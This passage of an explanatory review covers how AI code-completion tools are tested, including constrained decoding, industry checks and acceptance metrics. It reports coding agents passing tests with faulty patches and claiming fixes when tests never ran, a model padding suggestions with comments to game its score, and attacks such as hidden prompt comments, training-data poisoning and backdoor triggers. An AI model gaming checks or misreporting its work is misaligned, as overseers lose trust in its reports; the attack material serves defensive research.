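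Replacing a deprecated function's name is often not enough, because the arguments may also need to change. In pandas, the old call `df.append(new_rows)` becomes `pd.concat([df, new_rows])`, with `df` now part of the argument. A repair tool can insert the new function name and have the model rewrite the arguments, or it can add a note about the replacement to the prompt and request a new completion. A check for deprecated names would accept any call to `concat`, even one that omits `df` and loses the existing rows.

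### Preventing errors during generation

Constrained decoding prevents some errors instead of repairing them afterwards. It checks each token as the model writes it and rejects any that would make a valid program impossible. Mündler and colleagues applied it to TypeScript's type rules, which govern how a program may use numbers, text and other kinds of value:

1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, as usual.
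2. The decoder, the part of the system that picks tokens, draws one and adds it provisionally to the code.
3. A checker determines whether the code so far could still become a valid program. If it could, the token stays.
4. If it couldn't, the decoder sets that token's probability to zero, scales up the others and draws again.
5. The model may stop only when the program is complete and valid.

Formally, if *L* is the set of valid programs, the checker accepts an unfinished program *s* when *s* followed by some continuation *s′* is in *L*. An ordinary compiler can't do this because it checks only whole programs and would reject most unfinished ones.

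In the `is_int` example, the model has written `parseInt(num` and has to continue. Checking syntax alone rules out far fewer continuations than checking both syntax and types.

| Next piece of code | Syntax check | Type check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | rejects | rejects | The call isn't closed |
| `ber` | accepts | rejects | No variable has the name `number` |
| `()` | accepts | rejects | `num` is a number, not a function |
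| `, 10)` | accepts | rejects | `parseInt` needs text |
| `.toString()` | accepts | accepts | It turns the number into text |

The checker has to look ahead to accept the last option. Because `num` is a number and `parseInt` needs text, it searches for operations that lead from a number to text. It finds that `num.toString` is a function that returns text. With the constraint, CodeLlama continued with `.toString()` instead of `, 10)`.

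Mündler and colleagues tested models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of small programming problems. Type errors made up 94% of compilation errors, and syntax errors made up the other 6%. When the models wrote new code or translated it from another language, the constraint cut compilation errors by more than half. The share of programs that worked rose by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, so a pass rate of 60% would become 62% or 63%. The constraint helped more when the models repaired code that didn't compile, increasing correct repairs by 37% on average.

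### A stricter checker can make code worse

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) later tested the same method on the same six models and found the opposite effect on working code. They generated about 104,000 programs, with ten runs for each setting. Unconstrained generation did better at producing working code in every setting except two, where the difference wasn't significant.

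| HumanEval pass rate at the lowest temperature | With type constraint | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.0% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.0% | 74.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 72.3% | 82.3% |

Biagiola and colleagues blame gaps in the checker, which doesn't support imports, user-defined types or calls to functions that appear later in the file, though all are legal TypeScript. If the model starts to call a helper function before defining it, the checker rejects the name, and the model has to continue with code to which it assigns a low probability. Sometimes it then generates code until it reaches the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds.

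At the lowest temperature, Qwen's pass rate was ten points lower in the constrained runs, but only 3.5% of those runs ran out of time or tokens. Most of the loss must come from programs that finished within the limits and still failed.

A checker that accepts every valid program helps. When Biagiola and colleagues enforced complete syntax rules during generation, a model with 32 billion parameters performed 2.5% better than it did without constraints, and one with 2 billion performed up to 54% better. With incomplete rules, performance fell by as much as 97%. Completion models are usually small, so they could benefit the most, but real projects use many imports and user-defined types. A type checker that can't handle these would reject much of the code a programmer needs.

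Even a complete checker can't exclude code that is valid but wrong. In the `is_int` example, `num.toString(2)` also produces text, but in binary, so 3 becomes `"11"`. `parseInt` then reads this as eleven, and the function reports that 3 isn't a whole number. Type rules also accept a minus sign in place of a plus, `p1` in place of `p2` when both have the same type, and a database command open to SQL injection, because the command is ordinary text. To exclude such faults, a rule would have to specify what the program should do.

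### When a passing check misses the fault

Coding agents run repair loops on whole projects, where it can be hard to tell what a passing test shows. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) examined 118 repair attempts by two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2, on 31 tasks. In 33 attempts, the agent declared the task finished and both of its assigned checks passed.

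One task concerned Django's output wrapper, an object that passes text on to another output stream. Programs often hold text back and send it in batches, and calling `flush` should send it immediately. In Django, calling `flush` on the wrapper had no effect. The project's test for the fix did the following:

```python
stdout.write('Working...')
stdout.flush()
stdout.write('OK')
assert underlying_flush.called
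```

The test's last line checks only that something flushed the underlying stream. Qwen left the wrapper's `flush` broken and made `write` flush the stream every time, so the test's two writes were enough to make it pass. The other official tests that Gao had selected also passed. When Gao cleared the record after the first write and then called `flush`, nothing happened. The patch also crashed on output objects that have no `flush` function, which had worked before. Devstral repaired `flush` itself and passed the same test, so passing it didn't show whether a repair was good.

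The `flush` fault needed a new test, but running more of a project's existing tests could have caught some of the other faults. In a repair to how Django sorts database records, Qwen fixed sorting by one kind of key but deleted a line needed to sort by a related table. All six final checks passed, but other tests already in the project failed.

A check can also fail to run. One of Devstral's edits put an undefined name into a function that Django's test runner uses at startup, so the runner crashed before it reached either test. Devstral still reported the issue as fixed. A repair loop should therefore treat "the test didn't run" as a separate result from a pass or a failure.

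Agents can also judge a test record correctly but describe the evidence wrongly. In a separate experiment, Gao had two models judge records of test runs. All 122 verdicts they gave were correct, but 16 responses misstated the facts and another 11 claimed more than the record supported.

Gao chose tasks likely to reveal such problems and devised many of the extra tests after seeing the repairs, so the cases don't show how common false repairs are. The two models are also much smaller than the leading ones, though the same faulty patch would pass the `flush` test whichever model wrote it.

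## What do completion tools in daily use check before and after a suggestion is shown?

An inline suggestion has to appear within a fraction of a second, so most of the methods described so far are too slow. JetBrains, GitHub and Google therefore do most of their testing before they release a new version. The tools run only quick checks while the programmer types, and the companies later count how often people accept suggestions and keep the code. Those counts indicate whether people want the suggestions, but they are poor evidence of whether the code is correct. The figures below come from the companies themselves unless an independent study is named.

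### Testing a new version

Around the time it added Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Copilot, GitHub described more than 4,000 automated tests for major changes to the product. For some of these tests, engineers broke the code in about 100 projects that had passed their own tests, then checked whether a model could make the tests pass again. GitHub also ran its tests every day on the models already in use to see if their results got worse.

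GitHub tested the completion model it announced in October 2025 by inserting its suggestions into well-tested projects, then building each project and running its tests. It used a second language model to score the suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. GitHub's own developers then tried the model in their daily work. Finally, GitHub ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. GitHub reports that the acceptance rate rose by 12% and the number of characters users accepted and kept rose by 20%.

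JetBrains tests the whole tool as well as the model. *Full Line Code Completion* (Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 100 million parameters that runs on the programmer's computer and completes one line at a time. The test program starts the real editor, requests completions at fixed places in fixed files, and compares the results with the original code. It can detect faults in a filter or in the stored data, which a test of the model alone would miss. In one experiment, keeping only suggestions that reached the end of a line raised exact matches from 13% to 21% but barely changed the share of matching characters.

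A next edit model also needs tests in which the right answer is to suggest nothing. Duvvur and colleagues included cases where the programmer should stay on the current line, for instance because a variable name is only half typed. Their first model jumped too often because its training data contained far fewer of these cases than cases with a jump. After they added more, its accuracy improved on both kinds of case.

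### Checking each suggestion

JetBrains' single-line tool runs through these steps for every suggestion:

1. The model generates several candidate lines. It stops after 20 steps, or earlier if every unfinished candidate is less than a third as probable as the best finished one.
2. Filters remove candidates with low scores, profanity, secrets such as access keys, and dangerous commands such as `rm -rf`, which deletes files.
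3. The editor's code inspections remove candidates with undefined names, mismatched types or the wrong number of arguments. This is the slowest filter, so it runs last and has a time limit. If it can't reach a verdict in time, the tool doesn't show the suggestion.
4. The tool picks the most probable remaining candidate and closes any open brackets or quotation marks.

Suggestions appear after 150 milliseconds on average. Semenkin and colleagues say that the inspections filter out only 1% of valuable suggestions and allow the tool to suggest "only valid code", but valid code can still be wrong.

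The safety filter is also much narrower than a security scan. It can detect a command that is dangerous wherever it occurs, but not an SQL injection. Besides its filter for hard-coded passwords, Copilot has one for suggestions that match public code, according to GitHub's documentation. Whether a suggestion matches public code does not determine whether it is correct or secure.

### Why ten variants take too long

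Google's internal editor has a feature that adapts code after a programmer pastes it, for example by renaming a variable to suit its new surroundings. Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Paste*, report a median response time of 346 milliseconds, of which the model takes 257. CCTEST needs up to ten suggestions for one prompt. If the tool requested them one after another at this speed, the programmer would wait:

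10 × 346 ms ≈ 3.5 seconds

Even if the tool spent the other 89 milliseconds only once, the wait would still be about 2.7 seconds, and CCTEST took another 1.1 seconds to compare the results.

Sending all ten requests at once is faster, but the tool still has to wait for the slowest answer. If a tool met JetBrains' target of answering 90% of requests within 500 milliseconds, and response times were independent, all ten answers would arrive in time for only about 35% of prompts (0.9¹⁰). The real share could be higher, because a busy server tends to delay all ten together.

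Changing the prompt also keeps the tool from reusing earlier computation. Semenkin and colleagues found that processing the prompt took three to ten times as long as generating the suggestion, so their tool stores the processed prompt and reuses it in over 90% of requests. This works because the programmer has usually just added a few characters at the end. If CCTEST renames a parameter near the top, the model has to reprocess everything from that point on.

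| Check | Where it fits |
|---|---|
| Search for dangerous commands and keys | Before display |
| Syntax, undefined names and argument counts | Before display, with a time limit |
| Prediction of whether the programmer will accept | Before display, or before generation |
| Comparison of ten prompt variants | Release tests, or in the background on a sample of prompts |
| Building the project and running its tests | Release tests |
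| Scoring by a second language model | Release tests |
| Full security scan | Release tests, or after the programmer accepts the code |

The companies say they use the first three checks on live suggestions, and that they build, test and score before a release. The other two placements follow from how long these checks take.

### Withholding suggestions that people would reject

JetBrains' cloud tool shows 31% of the suggestions it generates, and users accept 31% of those, so fewer than one in ten ends up in the code. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* describes two small models intended to avoid this waste. The first uses 120 signals, such as typing speed, to determine whether to request a suggestion at all. The second also takes the finished suggestion as input and determines whether to display it. Both are trained on usage logs, in which an accepted suggestion counts as good and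 an ignored or dismissed one as bad.

JetBrains tested the second model on between 157 and 278 users per language.

| Relative change with the filter | Java | Python | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% |
| Suggestions actively dismissed, as a share of those shown | −36.7% | −15.5% | −35.0% |
| Share of code written by completion | −9.6% | −14.0% | −13.9% |

Only the rises in acceptance and the fall in dismissals for Java were statistically significant. The falls in completed code could be due to chance, but they occurred in all three languages, and JetBrains' offline tests had predicted them.

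A filter can raise the acceptance rate without improving the suggestions. Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions and users accept 31. A filter then hides 40 of them, including four that users would have accepted. The tool now shows 60, of which users accept 27. The acceptance rate rises from 31% to 45%, although users get less help. They also see 36 fewer unwanted suggestions, which may well be worth the loss of four useful ones.

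GitHub's figures for next edit suggestions show the same trade-off. GitHub compared each new model in 2025 with the one then in use. The last two columns below are calculated from its results, assuming that the acceptance and hide rates are shares of suggestions shown.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Number accepted | Number hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% | −3% |
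| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% | −35% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% | −44% |

In April, users accepted many more suggestions. In May and November, they accepted about as many as before, and the acceptance rate rose because they were shown fewer suggestions. GitHub had deliberately made the May model suggest less often, after users complained about too many suggestions. It then tried nearly 30 candidates over the summer before one did well enough in A/B tests to replace the May model.

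These filters predict what people will accept, and some have little or no information about whether the code is correct. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) describes a company's filter called Circuit Breaker, which relies on numerical features such as the number of lines before the suggestion. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a filter that decides from the programmer's behaviour before any code exists, so it can't detect faults in the code. JetBrains' filter does use the results of code inspections, but if users tend to accept a plausible bug, that bug appears in its training data as a good suggestion.

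### After the programmer accepts

The acceptance rate can change a lot while the suggestions stay the same. Google's paste feature at first removed a suggestion as soon as the programmer scrolled or moved the cursor. When Nguyen and colleagues kept each suggestion on the screen for at least two seconds, the acceptance rate rose by 30.4%. It also rose over time without any change to the model, because people began to accept imperfect suggestions and fix them by hand.

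The acceptance rate is also a poor guide to how much a tool helps. In JetBrains' A/B tests of the single-line tool, users accepted 38% of suggestions in Python and 18% in C and C++. Yet the share of code written by completion rose slightly more in C and C++, from 16% to 22%, than in Python, where it rose from 17% to 22%.

Companies measure whether accepted code stays in the file. At Google, 58% of the characters added by its paste feature were still there after 30 minutes, compared with 54% for ordinary code completion. JetBrains checked whether people undid or deleted more code when they had its single-line completion tool, and found no significant difference.

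Retention filters out some accidental or careless acceptances, but a suggestion with a bug that nobody notices for half an hour still counts as a success. Programmers may also delete correct code because their plans have changed.

*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) classifies 53,600 edits to accepted completions, most of which happened within 15 minutes. Of the recorded changes, 56% altered what the code did, 14% improved its quality, 10% adapted it to the programmer's preferences and 9% removed the completion. Removals made up 21% of first edits, but this isn't the share of all accepted completions that were removed, because it leaves out completions that were never edited. The changes to what the code did include adding new methods, so not all of them were corrections.

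### A field study of real completions

Outsiders can rarely check the companies' figures, because the usage logs are private. For *Language Models for Code Completion*, Izadi, Katzy and colleagues (2024) published a free extension for VS Code and JetBrains' editors and used it to gather data from more than 1,200 users for over a year. The extension requested suggestions from three open models, InCoder, UniXcoder and CodeGPT. It shuffled the suggestions and added them to the editor's usual list, so users couldn't tell which model had written each one.

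For 606,068 completions in 12 programming languages, Izadi and colleagues used an extension to record the line 30 seconds after the suggestion, and treated that version as the correct answer. Unlike an acceptance rate, this method can count a suggestion as correct when the user rejected it and then typed the same code. But if the user accepts a faulty line and doesn't fix it within 30 seconds, the method treats the faulty line as correct.

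Izadi and colleagues also read 1,690 requests and sorted the reasons for poor results into 18 types. The models' limitations accounted for 66.3% of the failures. Another 24.4% came from using completion where it didn't suit the task, such as expecting predictions the models weren't built to make. In the remaining 9.3%, the request was valid but the developer overwrote the result. Izadi and colleagues noticed that developers tended to reject correct predictions, so a rejection is weak evidence of a fault.

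To compare real use with benchmarks, Izadi and colleagues ran the same models on about 18,500 gaps in finished files, half placed at random and half at points where the extension would normally offer a suggestion. Neither set accurately reflected the results from real users. They suspect that the surrounding code explains the difference, because benchmark gaps are cut from complete programs, while a programmer is usually still working on the rest of the code. They also cite earlier research in which a model's performance dropped notably on completions from real use.

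The three models are far behind today's, so their failure rates are out of date. The problem with benchmarks may remain, since the test files that JetBrains and others use are also finished programs. The 2026 study of edits is the closest recent counterpart, but it starts from completions that people had already accepted, so it can't show how often people reject correct ones or how benchmark scores compare with actual use.

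### Training on acceptance

Some companies use data on which suggestions users accept to train the model itself. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* describes how the editor Cursor continually adjusts its suggestions using live data on what users accept and reject. A system trained this way could learn to write better code, to make fewer suggestions, or to write code that looks better than it is.

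A/B tests at JetBrains and GitHub provide good evidence that systems learn to suggest less. There is also some evidence that systems exploit flaws in a training goal. GitHub says that early versions of its 2025 completion model learned to make suggestions longer by filling them with comments, and that GitHub then penalised unnecessary comments. The reward came from GitHub's own scoring rather than from users, but whether users accept a suggestion is also an imperfect training goal.

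Training a model on the suggestions programmers accept could plausibly make its bugs more convincing, but this has not been measured. If programmers accept `i <= n` as readily as the correct `i < n`, training on their choices would not make the model more likely to suggest the correct version. If they accept the wrong version more often because it looks familiar, training would make the model more likely to suggest it. Testing this would require checking accepted suggestions for faults before and after such training, and none of these companies reports having done so.

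Users' impressions can't fill the gap. Research on Copilot found that acceptance rates strongly correlate with how productive people feel. But *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* also cites a trial from early 2025 in which experienced developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster but had actually taken about 20% longer. The trial covered AI assistance in general, and the tools have changed a lot since.

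## How does testing for faults relate to attacking a deployed coding tool?

A tester who renames a variable and an attacker who plants a misleading comment both change the prompt and see what the completion system does. Ordinary testing estimates how often users will meet a fault, while an adversarial evaluation estimates how much harm someone could cause on purpose. Worst-case testing falls between the two and looks for the otherwise harmless change to the prompt that makes the completions worst.

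| | Ordinary testing | Worst-case testing | Adversarial evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the input | A tester who imitates users | A tester who picks from a list of harmless changes | A tester who plays an attacker with stated powers |
| What they look for | How often faults occur | Any variant that causes a fault | An input that reliably causes a chosen fault |
| Attempts | One for each sampled prompt | A fixed number for each task | As many as the budget allows, each guided by earlier results |
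| What the result estimates | The fault rate on similar prompts | The share of tasks that survive every variant tried | The harm this attacker could do with this budget |

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) places CCTEST among methods that help developers measure how robust a model is. Such methods can change each prompt separately, whereas someone attacking other people's completions needs a change that works on many unseen prompts.

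### Three readings of one prompt

The mailing-list prompt from Pearce and colleagues' test of Copilot can serve all three purposes. Copilot's suggestions were open to SQL injection 24% of the time with the original wording and 37% of the time across all 17 versions of the prompt. An ordinary tester would prefer the figure from whichever prompts are more like the ones programmers write.

A worst-case tester would care more about the version with an insecure database function above the gap, where nearly every suggestion was vulnerable. An attacker who could add code to the file would also choose that version. An attacker who could change only the comment would have to use something like the claim that an injection flaw had been fixed, after which about half the suggestions were vulnerable. How many vulnerable suggestions an attacker could expect therefore depends on which parts of the file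 they can change.

The highest of 17 results is probably high partly by luck, so the chosen version needs a fresh test. Retesting matters even more when an evaluation searches thousands of candidates. To address this, Jenko and colleagues searched on one set of tasks and reported results on another.

### Why neither rate can replace the other

Let f(v) be the chance that variant *v* of a prompt leads to an insecure suggestion, and w(v) the share of ordinary prompts that look like *v*. Then:

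everyday rate = Σ w(v) × f(v)

attacker's best rate = the largest f(v) among the variants the attacker can produce

An attacker who can produce all the ordinary variants can cause the fault at least as often as it occurs in everyday use, because the highest rate for any variant can't be lower than the average. But the average doesn't limit how high that rate can be. Suppose one variant in a thousand always causes the fault. A test of 300 random variants has a 74% chance of missing it. If it does, the tester could correctly report with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of variants cause the fault. An attacker who tries 5,000 random variants has a 99% chance of finding one that works and can then use it on every request. Real attackers can also learn from near misses and use text outside any list of harmless changes.

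An attack success rate is also useless for estimating how often faults occur in everyday use. If one in a million ordinary prompts matches the attacker's variant, that variant adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to the everyday fault rate, even if the attack works every time.

### Insecure material already in the project

Some faults can occur without an attacker if a project already contains something insecure. In one reported case, a programmer using Cursor briefly opened a configuration file containing a secret key, and the editor later suggested the key in plain text elsewhere in the project. Adding the file to Cursor's exclusion list didn't stop this, because the list kept the file out of the project index but the key still reached the prompt through the record of recently viewed code.

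Lyu and colleagues cite this case in their study of next edit suggestions, which examines 12 ways a suggestion can introduce a weakness or leave one in place. They call these risk vectors and divide them into three groups:

- **Context contamination:** the model adds something insecure out of habit or copies it from the material in the prompt.
- **Transactional edits:** the programmer starts a series of related changes, and the model continues it without regard to security.
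- **Human–editor interaction:** the order in which the editor offers changes leads the programmer past a flaw.

To build test cases, the researchers used CodeQL to find insecure patterns in 1,000 popular Java projects. For the contamination cases, they left a gap in safe code and put insecure code or a secret in one source of context, such as the edit history. This produced 410 cases covering nine CWE categories. They ran each case ten times on Zeta, the open next edit model used in the Zed editor. They also reproduced 120 cases by hand, ten for each vector, in Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Zed and the AI code editor Trae.

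| Group | Risk vector | Fault | Zeta | Average of four editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The model's own habits | Uses weak encryption | 90% | 57.5% |
| Context | Recently viewed code | Copies a secret from another file | 70% | 77.5% |
| Context | Edit history | Repeats an insecure database query | 33% | 55% |
| Context | Undone edits | Brings back a deleted password | 100% | 90% |
| Context | Code around the cursor | Reads untrusted data unsafely | 80% | 100% |
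| Context | Other files | Copies unsafe file handling from test code | 100% | 100% |
| Edits | Logging | Logs a password after the programmer logs a harmless value | 82% | 87.5% |
| Edits | Visibility | Exposes a private function to web requests | 90% | 85% |
| Edits | Replaced component | Omits the new library's security settings | 46.4% | 62.5% |
| Interaction | Jumping ahead | Skips other places with the same flaw | 90% | 52.5% |
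| Interaction | Stopping early | Leaves a fix unfinished | 43% | 82.5% |
| Interaction | A run of good edits | Ends with an insecure query | 69% | 85% |

On average, Zeta failed in 74.44% of cases and the four editors in 77.92%. The editors' failure rates ranged from 74% for Zed to 81% for Copilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 120 cases each. Zeta's average weights every vector equally, although 300 of the 410 cases concern replaced components. Weighting every run equally would lower the average to about 55%.

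Lyu and colleagues built the scenarios to elicit the faults and describe the results as conditional failure rates, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of all next edit suggestions are insecure. They also report no matching runs with clean context, so we can't tell how much the insecure material raised the failure rates. Zeta, for example, might have handled file paths unsafely without seeing any test code. Sun and colleagues' experiment with coding agents is more informative about the effect of context, because each task had a secure and an insecure version of the surrounding project.

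The differences between sources of context are also hard to interpret because each source was paired with a different weakness. The gap between 33% for edit history and 100% for undone edits may therefore have little to do with the sources themselves. In the edit history cases, the code being edited already used safe queries, which gave the model a good example to follow. The undone edits involved a deleted password, which the model only had to repeat.

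### How reliable were the detectors?

For each vector, a program checked the finished code for one specific fault, such as a missing security setting. If the code didn't parse, or the fault depended on what the code meant, the researchers used a text search or a panel of five language models instead. At least four of the five models had to give the same answer, and the researchers settled the 51 cases where fewer did.

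Searching for one known fault is easier than finding weaknesses in general, so these detectors should be more accurate than an ordinary security scan. But a suggestion counted as insecure if any one of them flagged it, which makes false alarms more likely. Lyu and colleagues report neither precision nor recall for the combined detectors. The results from the four editors don't depend on the detectors, because people checked those suggestions.

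Lyu and colleagues simulated the developer in their interaction experiment. They report that insecure edits were accepted in 69% of cases after a run of correct ones, but this figure measures how often Zeta proposed an insecure edit. It can't show that a run of good suggestions makes people careless.

### The same model behaved differently in its editor

Lyu and colleagues compared how the failures were spread across the 12 vectors in Zeta and in the editors. A statistical measure of the difference, which is 0 for identical distributions, was only 0.0115, so they conclude that the editors barely change the overall pattern of risk. But this measure can be small even when single vectors differ a lot. The editors' average was 37.5 points lower than Zeta's for jumping ahead and 39.5 points higher for stopping early.

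Zed offers the best comparison because it uses Zeta. On its own, Zeta repeated insecure queries from the edit history in 33% of runs, while Zed did so in none of the ten cases. If Zed had the same average failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures in ten cases would be at most 0.67¹⁰, or 1.8%. But Zed did worse on unfinished fixes, failing in all ten cases, while Zeta failed in 43% of runs. The prompts that the researchers rebuilt for Zeta probably differed from the editor's own in some important way, or the editor handled the answers differently.

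Editors wait briefly before requesting a suggestion, and this delay may explain some of the interaction results. Lyu and colleagues think it interrupts a rapid series of jumps and gives the programmer time to notice a skipped flaw. During a fix with several steps, the same delay can make the work look finished.

### What programmers reported

The survey's published percentages cover the 269 of 385 respondents who passed an attention check. They came from a large IT company and an American university. Of these, 81.1% said they had seen insecure next edit suggestions, and 62.4% had seen test data, such as a hard-coded key, suggested for production code. Only 28.6% said they always reviewed suggestions thoroughly, and 55.0% said they accepted suggestions because the code looked clean. When they checked suggestions, 57.2% prioritized whether the code worked, and few looked at its security.

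The survey can't confirm the laboratory rates, because a respondent who saw just one insecure suggestion in a year could answer "yes". It also can't show who is good at spotting such suggestions. Lyu and colleagues treat the 37.5% who reported never seeing a leak of sensitive data as having missed one, but some of them may never have encountered one. The answers about checking are more convincing, because people have little reason to understate how careful they are. The true share who check security may be even lower than the reported 12.3%.

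### An attacker who can alter the prompt

Jenko and colleagues studied an outside attacker who wants a completion system to suggest insecure code to other people. Their attack, INSEC, adds a short comment, which the programmer never sees, to every request before it reaches the model. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, but does need a way to change the requests, such as a malicious editor extension. The comment is always the same, so adding it causes almost no delay.

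The tests covered Copilot as it was in June 2024, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and five open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They spanned 16 weaknesses in five programming languages. CodeQL checked 100 suggestions for each task, and was 98% accurate in a manual check of 50 results.

The attack raised the share of insecure suggestions by about 50 percentage points on average, and by up to 60. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the share rose from 22% to 73%. Preparing the attack for one weakness cost less than $10. An attack aimed at all 16 weaknesses at once was less effective but still nearly doubled the share of insecure suggestions.

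The systems remained useful for ordinary work. On completion tasks based on HumanEval, pass rates fell by less than 22% in relative terms for every system, and hardly at all for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot. A programmer would therefore have seen little sign of the attack. However, these pass rates don't cover the security tasks, so they don't show whether the insecure suggestions worked.

How much INSEC adds to an attacker's options is debatable. A malicious extension can already do harm more directly by running commands with the programmer's privileges. But a weakness that gets into a product can affect its users long after the programmer has removed the extension. Jenko and colleagues demonstrated the attack in a real editor but, for ethical reasons, didn't try it on programmers, so we don't know how many would have kept the insecure code.

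The tested systems are at least two years old, so the rates can't be applied to current ones. Still, the stronger models kept more of their usefulness under attack, so greater capability alone is no reason to expect more resistance.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also try to influence the model before anyone uses it, by adding material to the training data so that the model later suggests insecure code. This is called data poisoning. *You Autocomplete Me* (2020) demonstrated it for code completion. The poisoned models suggested insecure choices with high confidence, and some attacks affected only particular users.

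A static analyser can find poisoned training data that contains insecure code. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) therefore hid its poisoned material in places such as documentation text, which a scan of the code can miss. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) disguised the insecure code itself, so that detectors would also have trouble finding it in the model's suggestions.

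Testing with random variants can miss faults caused by poisoning. In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when the prompt has certain features, called triggers, so it could pass thousands of ordinary tests that don't include them.

Jenko and colleagues consider poisoning unrealistic against established commercial services, because outsiders usually can't influence training and can't change a model already in use. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) assumes only that the attacker can get a limited number of code samples into the training data. Anyone can publish code, but outsiders can't be sure that the provider will collect a particular sample and keep it after filtering. Earlier poisoning experiments were also narrower than the INSEC study, covering three or four weaknesses in a single language, according to Jenko and colleagues.

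### Planted project content

An attacker might instead plant material in a project or document that the tool will later read. Jenko and colleagues describe one such attack from 2025, which inserted code into the material that a system retrieves for its prompt. Preparing the attack required access to the model's internals, and the attack's developers didn't measure whether the system still wrote working code.

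The agents in Sun and colleagues' experiment wrote insecure code more often when the project already contained similar insecure code, so simpler material could have an effect too. An outsider could get insecure code accepted into the project, which would be a weakness in itself, and the tool might then repeat it elsewhere. Planted text could also influence which files an agent changes or which commands it runs, so the share of suggestions that are insecure would measure only part of the harm.

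### Defences against altered prompts

Jenko and colleagues measured several defences against INSEC.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a comment that asks for secure code | Insecure share falls from 76% to 62%, against 22% without an attack | Not measured |
| Removing non-ASCII characters, such as emojis | None once the attacker adapts: 73% with or without the restriction | Not measured |
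| Removing all comments | Not measured | Pass rate falls by about 10% |
| Rejecting improbable text, strict setting | Detects over 89% of altered prompts | Pass rate falls by over 70% |
| Rejecting improbable text, lenient setting | Detects none | None |

Losses on ordinary completion tasks are given in relative terms. Removing all comments after the attacker has added INSEC's comment should remove that one too. But programmers use comments to tell the system what they want, so removing them would make the system less helpful even when nobody is attacking.

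A fair test of a defence lets the attacker adapt to it. The ban on unusual characters might have looked effective against the original attack, but a new search that obeyed the ban found an attack that worked just as well. The comment asking for secure code was tested only against an attack prepared without it, so the 62% figure probably makes the defence look better than it is.

Providers could also watch for long series of similar requests, which a search for an attack would produce. Jenko and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. It would offer only partial protection, because attackers can prepare attacks on other models. Attacks prepared on two open models raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's share of insecure completions from 22% to 55% and 59%.

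An attacker could also get past a static analyser by choosing a weakness for which it has no rule.

### Training a model to write secure code

A provider can also add a small trained component to the model, leaving the original weights unchanged. He and Vechev (2023) presented one such method, SVEN, in *Large Language Models for Code*. SVEN's component is a prefix, a series of numerical vectors that the model processes before the prompt, and is only about 0.1% of the model's size.

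SVEN learned from 803 pairs of functions, each showing code before and after a security fix. For the model CodeGen-2.7B, training minimised a sum of three terms:

total loss = L_LM + 4 × L_CT + 1.6 × L_KL

The first term trains the model to write the code that the fix changed. The second makes it more likely to write the secure version of that code than the insecure one. The third keeps its predictions for the unchanged code close to the original model's. Too much weight on the second term makes the model write working code less often, and too much on the third weakens the security training.

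| CodeGen-2.7B | Original | With SVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code, nine weaknesses used in training | 59.1% | 92.3% |
| Secure code, four other weaknesses | 53.4% | 77.1% |
| Secure code, 13 further weaknesses | 49.1% | 57.3% |
| HumanEval problems solved in one attempt | 14.0% | 11.7% |
| HumanEval problems solved in 100 attempts | 41.6% | 41.0% |

Training took less than three hours, even for the largest model. He and Vechev consider the loss of working code slight, and it is when the model gets 100 attempts. But a completion tool usually shows one suggestion, and the rate of working code on a single attempt fell by 16% in relative terms. The benefit also depends heavily on whether the training data covered the weakness.

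SVEN wrote only secure code for every tested variant of the mailing-list prompt. This was an easy case because a quarter of the training programs involved SQL injection, more than any other weakness.

### How the training held up under hostile prompts

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested SVEN with harder changes. The secure share of its output fell from 93.7% by about 13 points when they reversed the security advice in comments, and by about 9 points when they rephrased comments as a beginner's questions. For SafeCoder, a method that trains the model itself, the share fell from 89.0% to 80.6% with the reversed advice and to 86.3% with the beginner's questions.

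Reversing the advice changes the request, so a system that omits input validation when a comment asks it to may be doing what the programmer wants. The beginner's questions are clearer evidence of fragility because they leave the task unchanged. After either change, the share of SVEN's code that was secure was still well above the original model's 59.1% on unchanged prompts.

A third method, PromSec, repeatedly rewrites code until a scanner finds no weaknesses. The share of its code rated secure rose from 88% to as much as 98% under hostile changes, which made Tessa and colleagues suspicious of the scanner. They then used a set of Python tasks with tests for both functionality and security.

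| | CodeQL finds no weakness | Passes the tests | Passes with reversed advice | Passes with beginner's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

A program that doesn't run can still pass a scanner, and 60% of PromSec's programs didn't run. In one case, PromSec wrote reasonable code for creating an encryption key but left out the function the task asked for.

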